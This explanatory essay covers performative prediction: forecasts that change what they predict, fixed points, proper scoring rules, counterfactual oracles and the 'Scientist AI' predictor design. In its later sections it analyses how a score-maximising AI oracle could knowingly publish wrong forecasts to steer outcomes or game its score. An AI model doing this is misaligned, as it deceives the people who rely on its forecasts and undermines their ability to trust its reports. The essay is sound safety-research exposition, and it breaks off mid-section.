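# Predicting the effect of one's own forecast, and choosing a forecast for its effect

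## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast that people read can change the event it is about. Economists have argued about such forecasts since the 1920s. Machine-learning researchers now study them as performative prediction, in which the forecast, or the model that produces it, changes its own target.

An invented example shows the mechanism. A forecasting site estimates the probability that a fundraising campaign will reach its target. If the site keeps its estimate to itself, the campaign has a 50% chance. If the site publishes a probability p, donors follow the forecast, because they would rather give to a campaign that looks likely to succeed. The chance then becomes

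f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

A published 80% makes the true chance 70%, while a published 20% drags it down to 40%.

### The response function and its fixed point

The response function f gives the true probability of the event once the forecast p is public. Here f is a straight line, to keep the arithmetic easy, and a few of its values show the site's difficulty.

| Published forecast p | True chance f(p) | Error of the forecast |
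|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30 points too low |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points too low |
| 60% | 60% | none |
| 80% | 70% | 10 points too high |
| 100% | 80% | 20 points too high |

The 50% row is the awkward one. Before publication, 50% is exactly right. The site publishes it, some donors take heart, and the chance moves to 55%. If the site corrects its forecast to 55%, the chance moves again, to 57.5%, and a further correction brings it to 58.75%. Each round halves the remaining distance to 60%, and at 60% the chase ends, because f(0.6) = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A forecast with this property, f(p) = p, is a fixed point: it is still correct after its publication has had its effect. (A single campaign either succeeds or fails, so "correct" here means that if the site published 60% for a great many campaigns like this one, about 60% of them would succeed.)

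Whether a fixed point exists was once a serious worry about social science. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would disturb the economy it described and so invalidate itself. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 by separating private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which do, and asking when a public prediction could still come true. They and Herbert Simon, who was working on election forecasts, found that a public prediction can come true if the response function is continuous, meaning that it makes no jumps.

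The argument needs only a pencil. Draw a square with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, and add the diagonal on which the two are equal. The response function starts somewhere on the left edge and ends somewhere on the right edge. Nobody can draw a line from one edge to the other, staying inside the square and never lifting the pencil, without touching the diagonal. Wherever the line touches it, there is a fixed point. (It may touch more than once, in which case several forecasts would each come true. The campaign's line crosses only at 60%.)

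The guarantee does not hold without continuity. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing if the published probability of many infections exceeds 50%, and do nothing otherwise. Distancing always keeps infections low, and without it they are always high. Every probability the forecaster could publish is therefore wrong, because any forecast above 50% leads to few infections and any forecast of 50% or below leads to many.

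Accuracy can also be defined less strictly than by the equation f(p) = p. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) takes his standard from work on whether statistical tests can tell forecasts and outcomes apart. He proves that, by this standard, social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data. A forecast can still be accurate about a bad outcome that it helped to produce, and Perdomo notes that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

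### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The campaign forecast is self-fulfilling because publishing a higher probability makes the event more likely. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing a higher probability makes the event less likely. Which of these happens depends on how readers respond to the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One predicts that a patient will probably die, so the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The other predicts that a discharged patient will probably be readmitted soon, so the hospital arranges follow-up care and the patient stays well at home.

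The best-documented self-defeating forecasts are warnings, and the 2022 famine projection for Somalia shows how hard their record is to interpret. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), an international system for grading hunger, projected famine in parts of the country for October to December. FEWS NET, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, said that the IPC had never before projected a famine when one was not already under way, and that timely aid could still avert the worst. That December, the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Somalia* (2022) found that conditions had not passed the famine thresholds, though many people had died.

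The projection may have helped prevent what it forecast, but the committee does not say that it caused the extra aid. The committee credited local communities and humanitarian agencies, which had scaled up their response. It also noted that the rains, though poor, were better than the July forecasts had suggested, and that most prices had stopped rising. The Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* does, however, attribute the 2017 funding response to a famine projection, and hunger stayed below the thresholds that time too. It would be odd to count either projection as a plain error. The 2022 projection explicitly assumed inadequate aid, so it described what would happen if nobody acted on the warning.

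This problem of interpreting the record is general. If a prediction market (where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability) gives one outcome an 85% chance and the other happens, the price may have been wrong, or it may have led people to act against the favourite. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that telling these apart requires knowing what would have happened without the forecast, which observation alone can never show. Experiments can provide that evidence. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, used them to study probabilistic election forecasts and found that the forecasts made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote.

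### Why honesty normally pays

So far, the forecaster's only motive has been to get the number right. Grading forecasters, or training an AI system to forecast, requires a score for accuracy, and the choice of score matters more than it first appears.

If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rule would encourage forecasters to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 60% expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for saying 60%, but only 0.40 for saying 100%.

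A proper scoring rule removes the temptation: if the forecast has no influence on the event, reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and proposed the quadratic score. Written so that higher is better, it is

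S = −(1 − p)² if the event happens, and S = −p² if it does not.

(Much of the literature drops the minus signs and treats the result as a penalty to minimise. The content is the same.) Let q be the true probability. The expected score is then

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, so the forecaster can only affect −(p − q)², which reaches its maximum of zero when p = q.

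Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who believes an event has a 50% chance of happening has an expected score of −0.25 if they report 50% and −0.29 if they report 70%. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses this score because an agent cannot raise its expected score by misreporting what it believes.

The two lines of algebra depend on q staying fixed while p varies. For the campaign, q is f(p), so the term q(1 − q) changes with the forecast, and a forecaster could in principle raise its score by making the outcome easier to predict. Propriety doesn't prevent this, because its definition excludes cases where q depends on p.

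### Training by gradient, and AI systems that only answer

An AI forecaster is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient training sets them through repeated small corrections. The model makes a forecast, and the training algorithm scores it against the recorded outcome. The algorithm then calculates, for each parameter, how the score would have changed if that parameter had been slightly larger. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The algorithm moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves the score, then goes on to the next case.

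A model whose only parameter is the forecast p itself shows how this works. Suppose p starts at 0.5 and the training data is a record of old campaigns, 60% of which succeeded. Each success pushes p up at a rate of 2(1 − p), and each failure pushes it down at a rate of 2p. At 0.5 the individual pushes are equally strong, but more of them are upward, so p rises. At 0.6 the upward pushes average 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the downward ones 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, so they cancel and p settles at the true frequency. The corrections shape the model this way whether or not it has a goal of scoring well.

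In this example the old campaigns are over, and no change in p can alter how they ended. Once a model is in use, however, its forecasts can affect the outcomes it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a bank that trains a model on past loans and then charges higher interest to customers the model rates as risky. The higher interest makes default more likely, so the data collected after the model's release differ from its training data. If training continues on the new data, the designers can either let the gradient count the forecast's effect on the outcome or exclude that effect with a stop-gradient, an operation that makes the training algorithm treat a value as a constant.

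The choice matters most for systems whose answers carry great authority. An oracle AI is a system that only answers questions. It seems easier to keep safe because it has no hands, accounts or tools of its own, but people still act on its answers. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, Rubi and Johannes imagine someone asking a highly trusted oracle about the stock market. The oracle predicts a rise, its readers buy, and their buying pushes prices up.

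### Two capacities

An oracle in this position might be able to predict its own influence, by working out what will happen if a given forecast is published, or to steer, by choosing a forecast because of what its publication will cause.

In the campaign example, a forecaster with the first capacity knows f. It can say that if the site published 90%, the chance would be 75%. It can also find the forecast that stays true after publication, 60%. A forecaster that didn't know f could find that number only by trial and error. A forecaster that steers might publish 90% because it wants the campaign to succeed, even though it knows that 90% is false. Steering requires a preference among outcomes, or some pressure with the same effect, and knowing f does not obviously provide either. For example, a doctor may know that a grim prognosis would crush a patient and still give the honest figure.

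Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, base a design for safe AI on this distinction. The core of their Scientist AI is a predictor that estimates how probable statements about the world are, given a fixed body of data. They want it to forecast the behaviour of agents and the consequences of actions, including the effects of its own released answers, but never to choose an answer for the sake of those effects. They call such a predictor disinterested, and propose to get it by a training process that never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause.

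Whether this can work depends on whether a stop-gradient prevents a predictor from knowing its own influence, using that influence, both or neither. It also depends on whether a predictor that does come to know its influence will start to choose forecasts for their effect. Rubi and Johannes worry that an oracle judged on accuracy has an incentive to push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. Bengio and colleagues think that training can avoid creating any such incentive, even in a predictor that understands exactly what its answers will do.

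## Predicting one's own influence

A forecaster can predict its own influence if it can state f(p) for every forecast p it could publish, including those it never will. For the fundraising campaign, this means knowing the whole line f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. If a site has always published 60% for such campaigns, and 60% of them have succeeded, its record gives only one point on the line. The record doesn't show whether publishing 90% would raise the chance to 75% or leave it at 60%.

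Different campaigns respond differently, so a full definition has to include the features of the case. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write it as

M(x, p) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = p)].

Here x is the features, such as the size of the target and the number of early donors, Y is the outcome, and Ŷ is the published prediction. The "do" means that someone sets the published prediction to p, and the expression gives the average outcome for cases with features x when they do. If Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this average is the probability of success, and for a single campaign M is the response function f.

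A self-modelling predictor is one that can represent its own output as a cause of later events. It need not be conscious or have a sense of self. A navigation service has such a predictor if its traffic forecasts account for drivers who will change route after reading them.

### When accuracy depends on it

A site that ignores its influence publishes 50% for the campaign, but the true rate after publication is 55%. Better research on the campaign would not correct this error.

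Ignoring influence also causes errors when forecasts change. Say the site used to publish 20% for a certain kind of campaign, and 40% of those campaigns succeeded. An analyst who has the results but not the old forecasts concludes that such campaigns succeed 40% of the time. The site then switches to publishing 60%, and 60% succeed. The analyst's estimate is now 20 points too low, although the campaigns are no different. The error is half of the 40-point change in the forecast, because f has a slope of 0.5. For linear effects like this one, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that a model trained without the past predictions will make this error unless predictions have no effect or the new ones match the old.

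Many forecasts affect what they predict too little for it to matter. A weather forecast does not change whether it rains, and a navigation service with few users hardly changes traffic. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a service with millions of users can change traffic, so its best prediction may be very different from a small competitor's.

### Coping without knowing f

A forecaster that cannot state f can avoid the error in three ways. It can forecast only what it cannot affect, forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast, or keep retraining on the results until its forecasts stop changing.

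In the stylised Covid-19 example, the government imposes social distancing if the forecast is bad enough, so any single published probability of high infections is wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by predicting that infections will be low if the government imposes distancing and high if it does not. The forecast for whichever action the government takes then comes true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls a target like this, infections conditional on the government's decision, forecast-invariant.

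This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition and no hidden cause affects both the condition and the outcome. Public fear could be such a cause, since frightened people both demand distancing and stay home voluntarily. An alarming forecast might then lead the government to impose distancing even where people are not very frightened, and infections under distancing would be higher than the earlier record suggested. The paper proves that forecasters who know only which variables affect which cannot guarantee a correct forecast under any weaker assumptions.

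Climate scientists make conditional forecasts when they project temperatures for several pollution scenarios. The 2022 projection for Somalia was conditional too, since it assumed inadequate aid. The drawback is that readers don't learn which scenario will come about. The record also cannot show whether the forecaster was right about the scenario that never happened. (Forecasters can instead stay with what they cannot affect by looking only a short way ahead. The same paper cites Covid-19 forecasts from 2021 whose horizon was too brief for new public health measures to make much difference.)

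Predicting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast is the idea behind the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed because an oracle might otherwise manipulate its readers. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases people do read the answer, but the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens. The reward is therefore

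R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it does not. A hidden answer cannot change F, so the usual argument for honesty applies. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F in the case where nobody reads its answer. For the campaign, that is 50%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network learned only from hidden answers, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published answers did not, because it was still predicting the profits of companies whose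 forecasts nobody had read. (A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.)

Forecasting what would happen if no one read the forecast is often more useful than forecasting what will happen once people read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want to keep its predictions from coming true. A counterfactual oracle can report a disaster that its own warning will prevent, unlike a forecaster whose predictions must still be correct after publication.

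The design works only if the hidden cases are informative. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work learns to answer well only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. People also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by having them happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual oracle with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not, and only the second affects the reward.

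Retraining, by contrast, aims at a forecast that is right after people have read it. After each batch of campaigns, the site publishes the success rate it has just observed, and its forecasts climb from 50% towards 60%. They would reach 60% even if the site's operators didn't know that the forecasts had any effect and believed instead that donors were becoming more generous every season.

Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable forecast, though. Suppose that drivers avoid a road in response to a published probability p of a traffic jam, so that the true probability is f(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 50% would be accurate, but simple retraining that starts at 30% alternates between 70% and 30% and never reaches 50%.

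| Round | Campaign: published | Campaign: observed | Road: published | Road: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 55% | 57.5% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 58.75% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 58.75% | 59.375% | 70% | 30% |

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a 2020 theorem that explains the difference. Retraining converges if the penalty function is smooth and sufficiently curved, and if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. For a single forecast with the quadratic score and a straight-line f, the condition is that the slope of f lies strictly between −1 and 1. The size of the slope is then the factor by which the remaining distance shrinks in each round, which is why the campaign's error halves. The road has a slope of −1 and just fails the test. (Smaller corrections would solve this particular problem. Moving halfway from 30% to the observed 70% lands on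 50% at once.)

The forecast that retraining settles on is called performatively stable. It scores best if the outcome probabilities it has produced are held fixed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such forecasts to echo chambers, because the data that the forecast has shaped give no reason to change it. Those data also don't show how other forecasts would turn out, so a site that has settled on 60% by retraining still has no data on what would happen at 90%.

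Settling takes a lot of data. To measure a success rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point, the site needs about 2,500 campaigns per round, and in every round it publishes a forecast that is somewhat wrong. Waiting longer between releases reduces the number of releases but increases the total data it needs. Retraining can also make a model worse. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model's false positive rate rose after it was retrained on data produced when people relied too heavily on its predictions.

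The site faces a further difficulty if it tries its forecasts on a small group of readers before releasing them to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how wrong a model can be in this situation. In the worst case, the trial group reacts in ways that make the predictions true, but the wider population reacts in ways that make them false. They illustrate the result with German employment records. Job centres offer training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and if the training works, it makes the prediction false. As more people enter training because of the predictions, the guarantee about the model's accuracy in the population becomes weaker.

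### Solving for the fixed point

A forecaster that knows f can skip the retraining. It solves p = 0.3 + 0.5p, finds that p = 0.6, and publishes 60% the first time.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in 1954 that some figure will come true if f is continuous, but the forecaster needs values of f to find it.

One way to find the fixed point is to keep halving the range that contains it. For this f, the fixed point lies above p if f(p) is higher than p, and below p if f(p) is lower. For the campaign, f(0.5) is 55%, so 50% is too low. Next, f(0.75) is 67.5%, so 75% is too high. Then f(0.625) is 61.25%, so 62.5% is also too high, and f(0.5625) is about 58.1%, so 56.25% is too low. These four evaluations narrow the range to between 56.25% and 62.5%, and a few more will bring it close to 60%. The same method finds the fixed point of 50% for the road, where retraining fails.

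The site publishes none of the forecasts it tries along the way, which is why the definition of the capacity includes forecasts that the forecaster will not issue. The site determines that it should publish 60% partly by working out what would happen if it published 75%.

Lucky guesses aside, a forecaster therefore needs self-modelling to be right the first time with an unconditional forecast that people read, but can be right eventually without it. Conditional forecasts and counterfactual oracles can also be right the first time without self-modelling, but they are answers to a different question. Being right eventually may be good enough for routine loans or campaigns. It is much less useful for a famine or an election, since neither repeats under the same conditions often enough for a forecaster to learn from its mistakes.

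### Learning f from recorded forecasts

A forecaster can try to learn the response function, which describes how readers behave, from their past behavior. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose recording every published prediction alongside the features of the case and the outcome. They then train a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the earlier prediction, a method they call predicting from predictions. Because the earlier prediction is an input, the forecaster can change it to 90% and see what outcome the second model predicts.

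The effect of a prediction is hard to estimate because organisations usually calculate their predictions from the features. If the site always published 50% for a particular kind of campaign, and 55% succeeded, the records fit f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. They fit f(p) = 0.55 equally well, which would mean the forecasts have no effect. If the site published 80%, the chance of success would be 70% under the first function and 55% under the second, but it has never published 80% for such a campaign. More records of the same kind would not show which function is correct. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, data from any such fixed rule leave M undetermined.

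They identify three circumstances in which the records are enough. The simplest is when the site adds random noise to its forecasts, so that similar campaigns receive different ones. If half of them get 40% and the other half get 60%, their success rates will be 50% and 60%. A 10-point difference in outcomes for a 20-point difference in forecasts gives a slope of 0.5. Without an assumption about the shape of f, the method reveals f only at the forecasts that the noise has produced. It also requires the site to publish figures that it has deliberately distorted. In lending, random predictions would mean random interest rates, which regulation does not currently allow.

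The records can also be enough if the predictor is more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose that, apart from any effect of the forecast, the chance of success rises in a straight line with the number of early donors. If the site's formula also includes the square of that number, its forecasts will follow a curve, and a matching curve in the outcomes can only have come from the forecasts.

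Rounding helps in a similar way. If the site publishes only "likely" or "unlikely", campaigns just above and just below the cut-off are almost identical but receive different labels. A jump in the success rate at the cut-off therefore measures the effect of the label. Both this method and the one that relies on a complicated predictor assume that the effects of the features and the forecast add together. Rounding depends on this assumption more the further a case is from the cut-off.

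To test the approach, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took people's features from census data and simulated the effect of predictions on the outcome. They trained the second model on outcomes produced under one predictor and tested it under a very different one. When the original predictor was a fixed linear formula, the second model did worse with the predictions as an input than without them. It counted the features' effects as part of the predictions' effect, so it greatly overestimated how much the predictions changed the outcome. When the original predictions contained even a little noise, came from a more complicated formula or had been rounded, the second model did as well as one trained directly under the new predictor.

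These experiments show that the method can recover a response function that the experimenters built in, but not how real readers respond. The analysis also assumes that a prediction affects only the case it is about, which would be false if a good forecast for one campaign drew donors away from another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one use of the approach outside the laboratory, to evaluate a system that warns Wisconsin schools about pupils at risk of dropping out. If the warnings work, a higher predicted risk should itself reduce the chance that the pupil drops out.

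### Asking what a release would do

Bengio and colleagues want the predictor in their Scientist AI to be able to answer questions about its own influence. They require its training to cover interventional queries, which have the form "how likely is y if the forecast q is released?" and treat the release as an action from outside. In their notation, the answer is

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and Q̃ is the answer that people actually see. The released answer may concern y itself or something else. One could ask how a published forecast for one campaign would affect the chances of its rival.

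A predictor has to treat the release of its forecast as an action. Suppose that some campaigns are unusually strong, with the response function 0.4 + 0.5p, and that the site publishes 90% only for these. Then 85% of the campaigns with a published 90% will succeed, but publishing 90% for an ordinary campaign would give it only a 75% chance. A predictor that treated its own hypothetical release as evidence would infer from the 90% forecast that the campaign was strong, and would answer 85%. An intervention sets the forecast to 90% from outside, which provides no new information about the campaign, so the correct answer for an ordinary one is 75%.

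For the same reason, supposing that a forecast is released may change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. Publishing 90% may bring in donors tomorrow, but it cannot change how many people gave yesterday, and it is not evidence of how many did, because the 90% figure was set from outside. Bengio and colleagues treat everything that could have influenced the training data as part of the past, along with the candidate theories of how the world works. A predictor that considers what would happen if it released 90% should therefore not revise its view of how donors behave in general.

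Each interventional query has a definite answer, whether or not the forecast it supposes would come true. The condition f(p) = p matters only when deciding what to publish. In the Scientist AI, an explicit program around the predictor, called the scaffold, decides which queries to ask and which answers to release. The scaffold looks for a value q that the predictor would still give if q were public, and if there are several, it has to choose one.

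Bengio and colleagues suggest two ways to teach the predictor to answer such queries. Developers can generate training statements in the "do" notation from small pieces of causal models. They can also set up toy cases in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, and add the results to the training data. Neither method passes a training signal back through the released forecast. The findings of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest that developers should choose at least some of the toy forecasts at random. If the features of each case determined its forecast, the predictor might be unable to separate the forecast's effect from that of the features.

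The predictor needs this preparation because the design rules out learning by trial and error within a training run. If people observe the effects of its released answers, they can add those observations only to a larger dataset for a later run. Until then, the predictor must infer its influence from the existing data.

It is uncertain how well a predictor could estimate its own influence. Bengio and colleagues assume that future events have the same causal mechanisms as past ones. This is plausible for donors' responses to a familiar forecasting site. But the response to an AI forecaster also depends on how far people trust it, and they might trust a very accurate system more than any forecaster in the training data. Even a modest underestimate of the response could matter. If the predictor estimated the slope of the campaign's response function at 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would calculate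 a fixed point of 50%. The site would publish 50% and the true rate would be 55%, the same result as if the predictor had ignored the forecast's influence.

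## Choosing a forecast for its effect

A forecaster steers if it chooses a forecast because of what publishing it will cause. A forecaster can affect the outcome without steering. For example, publishing a forecast of 60% for the fundraising campaign raises its chance of success from 50% to 60%, but a site that publishes 60% because that number will be right is not steering.

The obvious reason to steer is to bring about a particular outcome. The site's owners may support the campaign or have a financial stake in it. The motive can also be a good one, since an analyst might exaggerate the risk of a famine to bring in aid. But a forecaster can also steer without caring whether the campaign succeeds. One aiming only for a high accuracy score may publish whichever forecast makes the result easiest to predict.

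### Steering for a better score

The expected quadratic score is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), where q is the true probability. The first term penalizes error. The second penalizes unpredictability, and it applies even to a forecaster who knows q exactly. This second penalty is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.16 for one with an 80% chance and zero for a certainty. For the campaign, q is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so the choice of forecast changes both penalties.

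| Published forecast | True chance | Charge for error | Charge for unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | −0.25 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

A forecaster that publishes 60% is exactly right and expects a score of −0.24. If it publishes 100%, the true chance becomes 80%, so the forecast is 20 points too high, but the expected score rises to −0.20. The error lowers the expected score by 0.04, while the extra donors make success more certain, which raises it by 0.08. A forecaster that maximises its expected score therefore publishes 100% even though it knows this forecast is wrong.

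(For this f, the two charges add up to an expected score of 0.1p − 0.3. Every ten points added to the forecast earn another 0.01, so exaggeration pays until the scale runs out.)

A weaker campaign might have f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Its fixed point is 40%, and the expected score is −0.2 − 0.1p, which is highest when p is zero. The score-maximiser therefore announces that the campaign has no chance, donors stay away, and the true chance falls to 20%. For both campaigns, the score-maximiser's forecast makes the likelier outcome even more likely.

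Suppose a forecaster wants campaigns to succeed and values each success as much as w points of score. For the weaker campaign, raising the forecast by ten percentage points lowers the expected score by 0.01 and raises the chance of success by five percentage points, which is worth 0.05w. If w is more than 0.2, the forecaster publishes 100%, which raises the chance of success to 70%. So among forecasters who know f, one who wants to be right would publish 40% for this campaign, one who wants to score well would publish 0%, and one who wants it funded would publish 100%.

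A scoring rule can make a forecaster that wants only a high score act as if it wanted a particular outcome. For example, the quadratic score could include a one-point bonus whenever a campaign succeeds. The rule would still be proper, because a forecaster without influence can't affect whether it gets the bonus and so still does best by reporting its true belief. But a forecaster with influence would score highest by publishing 100% for both campaigns, as a supporter of the campaigns would.

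### Performatively optimal forecasts

A forecast p is performatively optimal if it maximises S(p, f(p)), the expected score when the outcome has the probability f(p) that the forecast produces. For the original campaign, the optimal forecast is 100%. The fixed point of 60% is performatively stable but not optimal.

Much of the research on performative prediction treats the optimum as the goal, because a lender, for example, wants low losses on the customers it will actually have. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) consider a questioner who wants an honest forecast but doesn't know f. The expert, human or AI, knows f and maximises its expected score. A forecast is honest if it matches what the expert believes once the forecast is out, so an honest forecast is a fixed point. They ask whether any strictly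 proper scoring rule (one under which the true belief is the only best report when the forecast has no influence) would make the expert honest.

No such rule always gives a fixed point the highest score. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a response function with only that fixed point under which another forecast scores higher.

The reason is that a proper scoring rule must give honest forecasters a higher expected score at some probabilities than at others. A forecast's expected score is an average of its scores for success and failure, weighted by their true probabilities, so each forecast has a straight line when its expected score is plotted against the true probability of success. Honest forecasters always get the score on the highest line, and the highest parts of the crossing lines form a curve that sags in the middle. If honest forecasters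 had the same expected score at every probability, all forecasts would share one line, and forecasters would have no reason to be honest.

If readers are so suggestible that f(p) = p, every forecast comes true. The expert can then pick any point on the sagging curve, and it won't pick 60% if another point is higher. If readers are slightly less suggestible, with f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, only a forecast of 60% comes true. But publishing 100% gives the campaign a 96% chance and has an expected score of −0.04, compared with −0.24 for the honest 60%.

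In that last case the forecast is only four points too high, but publishing it instead of 60% moved the chance of success by 36 points. Anyone who checked the site's record would find it close to accurate. A small error is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster isn't steering, and almost no evidence when readers are very suggestible.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the optimal forecast is normally not an honest one. If the response function f is smooth and random, then under mild conditions there is zero probability that an optimal forecast between 0% and 100% is also a fixed point. With two outcomes, such a forecast can be a fixed point only if f is flat there, so that small changes in the forecast have no effect, or if the fixed point is at the bottom of the sagging curve, which is at 50% for the quadratic score.

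### How large the error can be

The error of an optimal forecast depends on how strongly readers respond and on the scoring rule. For the quadratic score and two outcomes, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive comes to

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|,

where L is the steepest slope of f. The campaign has a slope of 0.5 and an optimal forecast of 100%, so the bound is 25 points, and the actual error is 20.

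The error equals the bound if the optimal forecast is strictly between 0% and 100% and f is a straight line with a positive slope. For example, a popular campaign whose donors pay less attention to forecasts might have f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p. The honest forecast is then 80%. The optimal forecast is 90%, which makes the true chance 82%, and the error of eight points equals the bound, 0.2 × 40. If L is below 1, the distance between the optimal forecast and the fixed point is also bounded, by the error bound divided by 1 − L. In this example that is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 points, which is the actual distance.

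The logarithmic score encourages less exaggeration than the quadratic score. It is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and large language models learn by minimising its negative, the cross-entropy loss. Forecasting 100% risks an infinite penalty, so the score-maximiser stops at about 82% for the original campaign. The true chance is then about 71%, so the forecast is still 11 points too high.

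With two outcomes, a better scoring rule can almost remove the error. Given any limit on the slope of f, Oesterheld and colleagues construct an exponential proper rule that keeps the error as small as one likes. For example, a rule of this kind gives a score of e^(50p) × (1.02 − p) if the campaign succeeds and e^(50p) × (0.02 − p) if it fails. Under this rule, the score-maximiser publishes 62%, and the true chance is 61%.

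The drawback of this rule is that the stakes vary enormously. The same small misreport lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is a half. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake on one question and a few cents on the next. A model trained on such a rule might forecast badly near 50%, where mistakes would barely affect its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a guarantee this tight has this defect, even if one looks only at probabilities between a quarter and three-quarters.

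With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule, even an impractical one, can guarantee that the error stays below a certain level. That level depends on the limit on how strongly readers respond, and for weak responses it is at least proportional to their strength. Roughly, a forecaster can misstate the relative chances of two outcomes to change the chance of a third, and no rule makes every such misstatement unprofitable. Most questions of interest have more than two possible answers, so this result matters more than the hopeful one for two outcomes.

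Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated score-maximising experts under the quadratic score. With two outcomes and a linear response function f, the largest error was half the slope of f for slopes up to 0.5, so a slope of 0.2 allows errors of up to ten percentage points. The largest error shrank at steeper slopes because f approached the line on which every forecast is accurate.

They generated 1,000 random response functions for forecasts over five outcomes. Each function consists of five lists of probabilities. The first list gives the chances of the five outcomes if the forecast puts 100% on the first outcome, the second list gives them if it puts 100% on the second, and so on. If the forecast spreads its probability over several outcomes, the true probabilities are an average of the lists, weighted by the forecast. The calculation finished in time for 948 of the functions. They measured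 error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the forecast and the true probabilities. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives an error of about 0.10.

| Five outcomes, 948 response functions | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the optimal forecast | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
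| Distance from the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

The strength of the response correlated only weakly with the error (0.31), and the position of the fixed point mattered more. These figures aren't estimates for real forecasters, because a random number generator replaced the readers and the experts knew f perfectly. They do show that errors of five or ten points can occur without an unusual response function.

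### Conditional forecasts do not remove the motive

Conditional forecasts can keep a forecaster that doesn't know f from error, but they don't protect its readers from steering.

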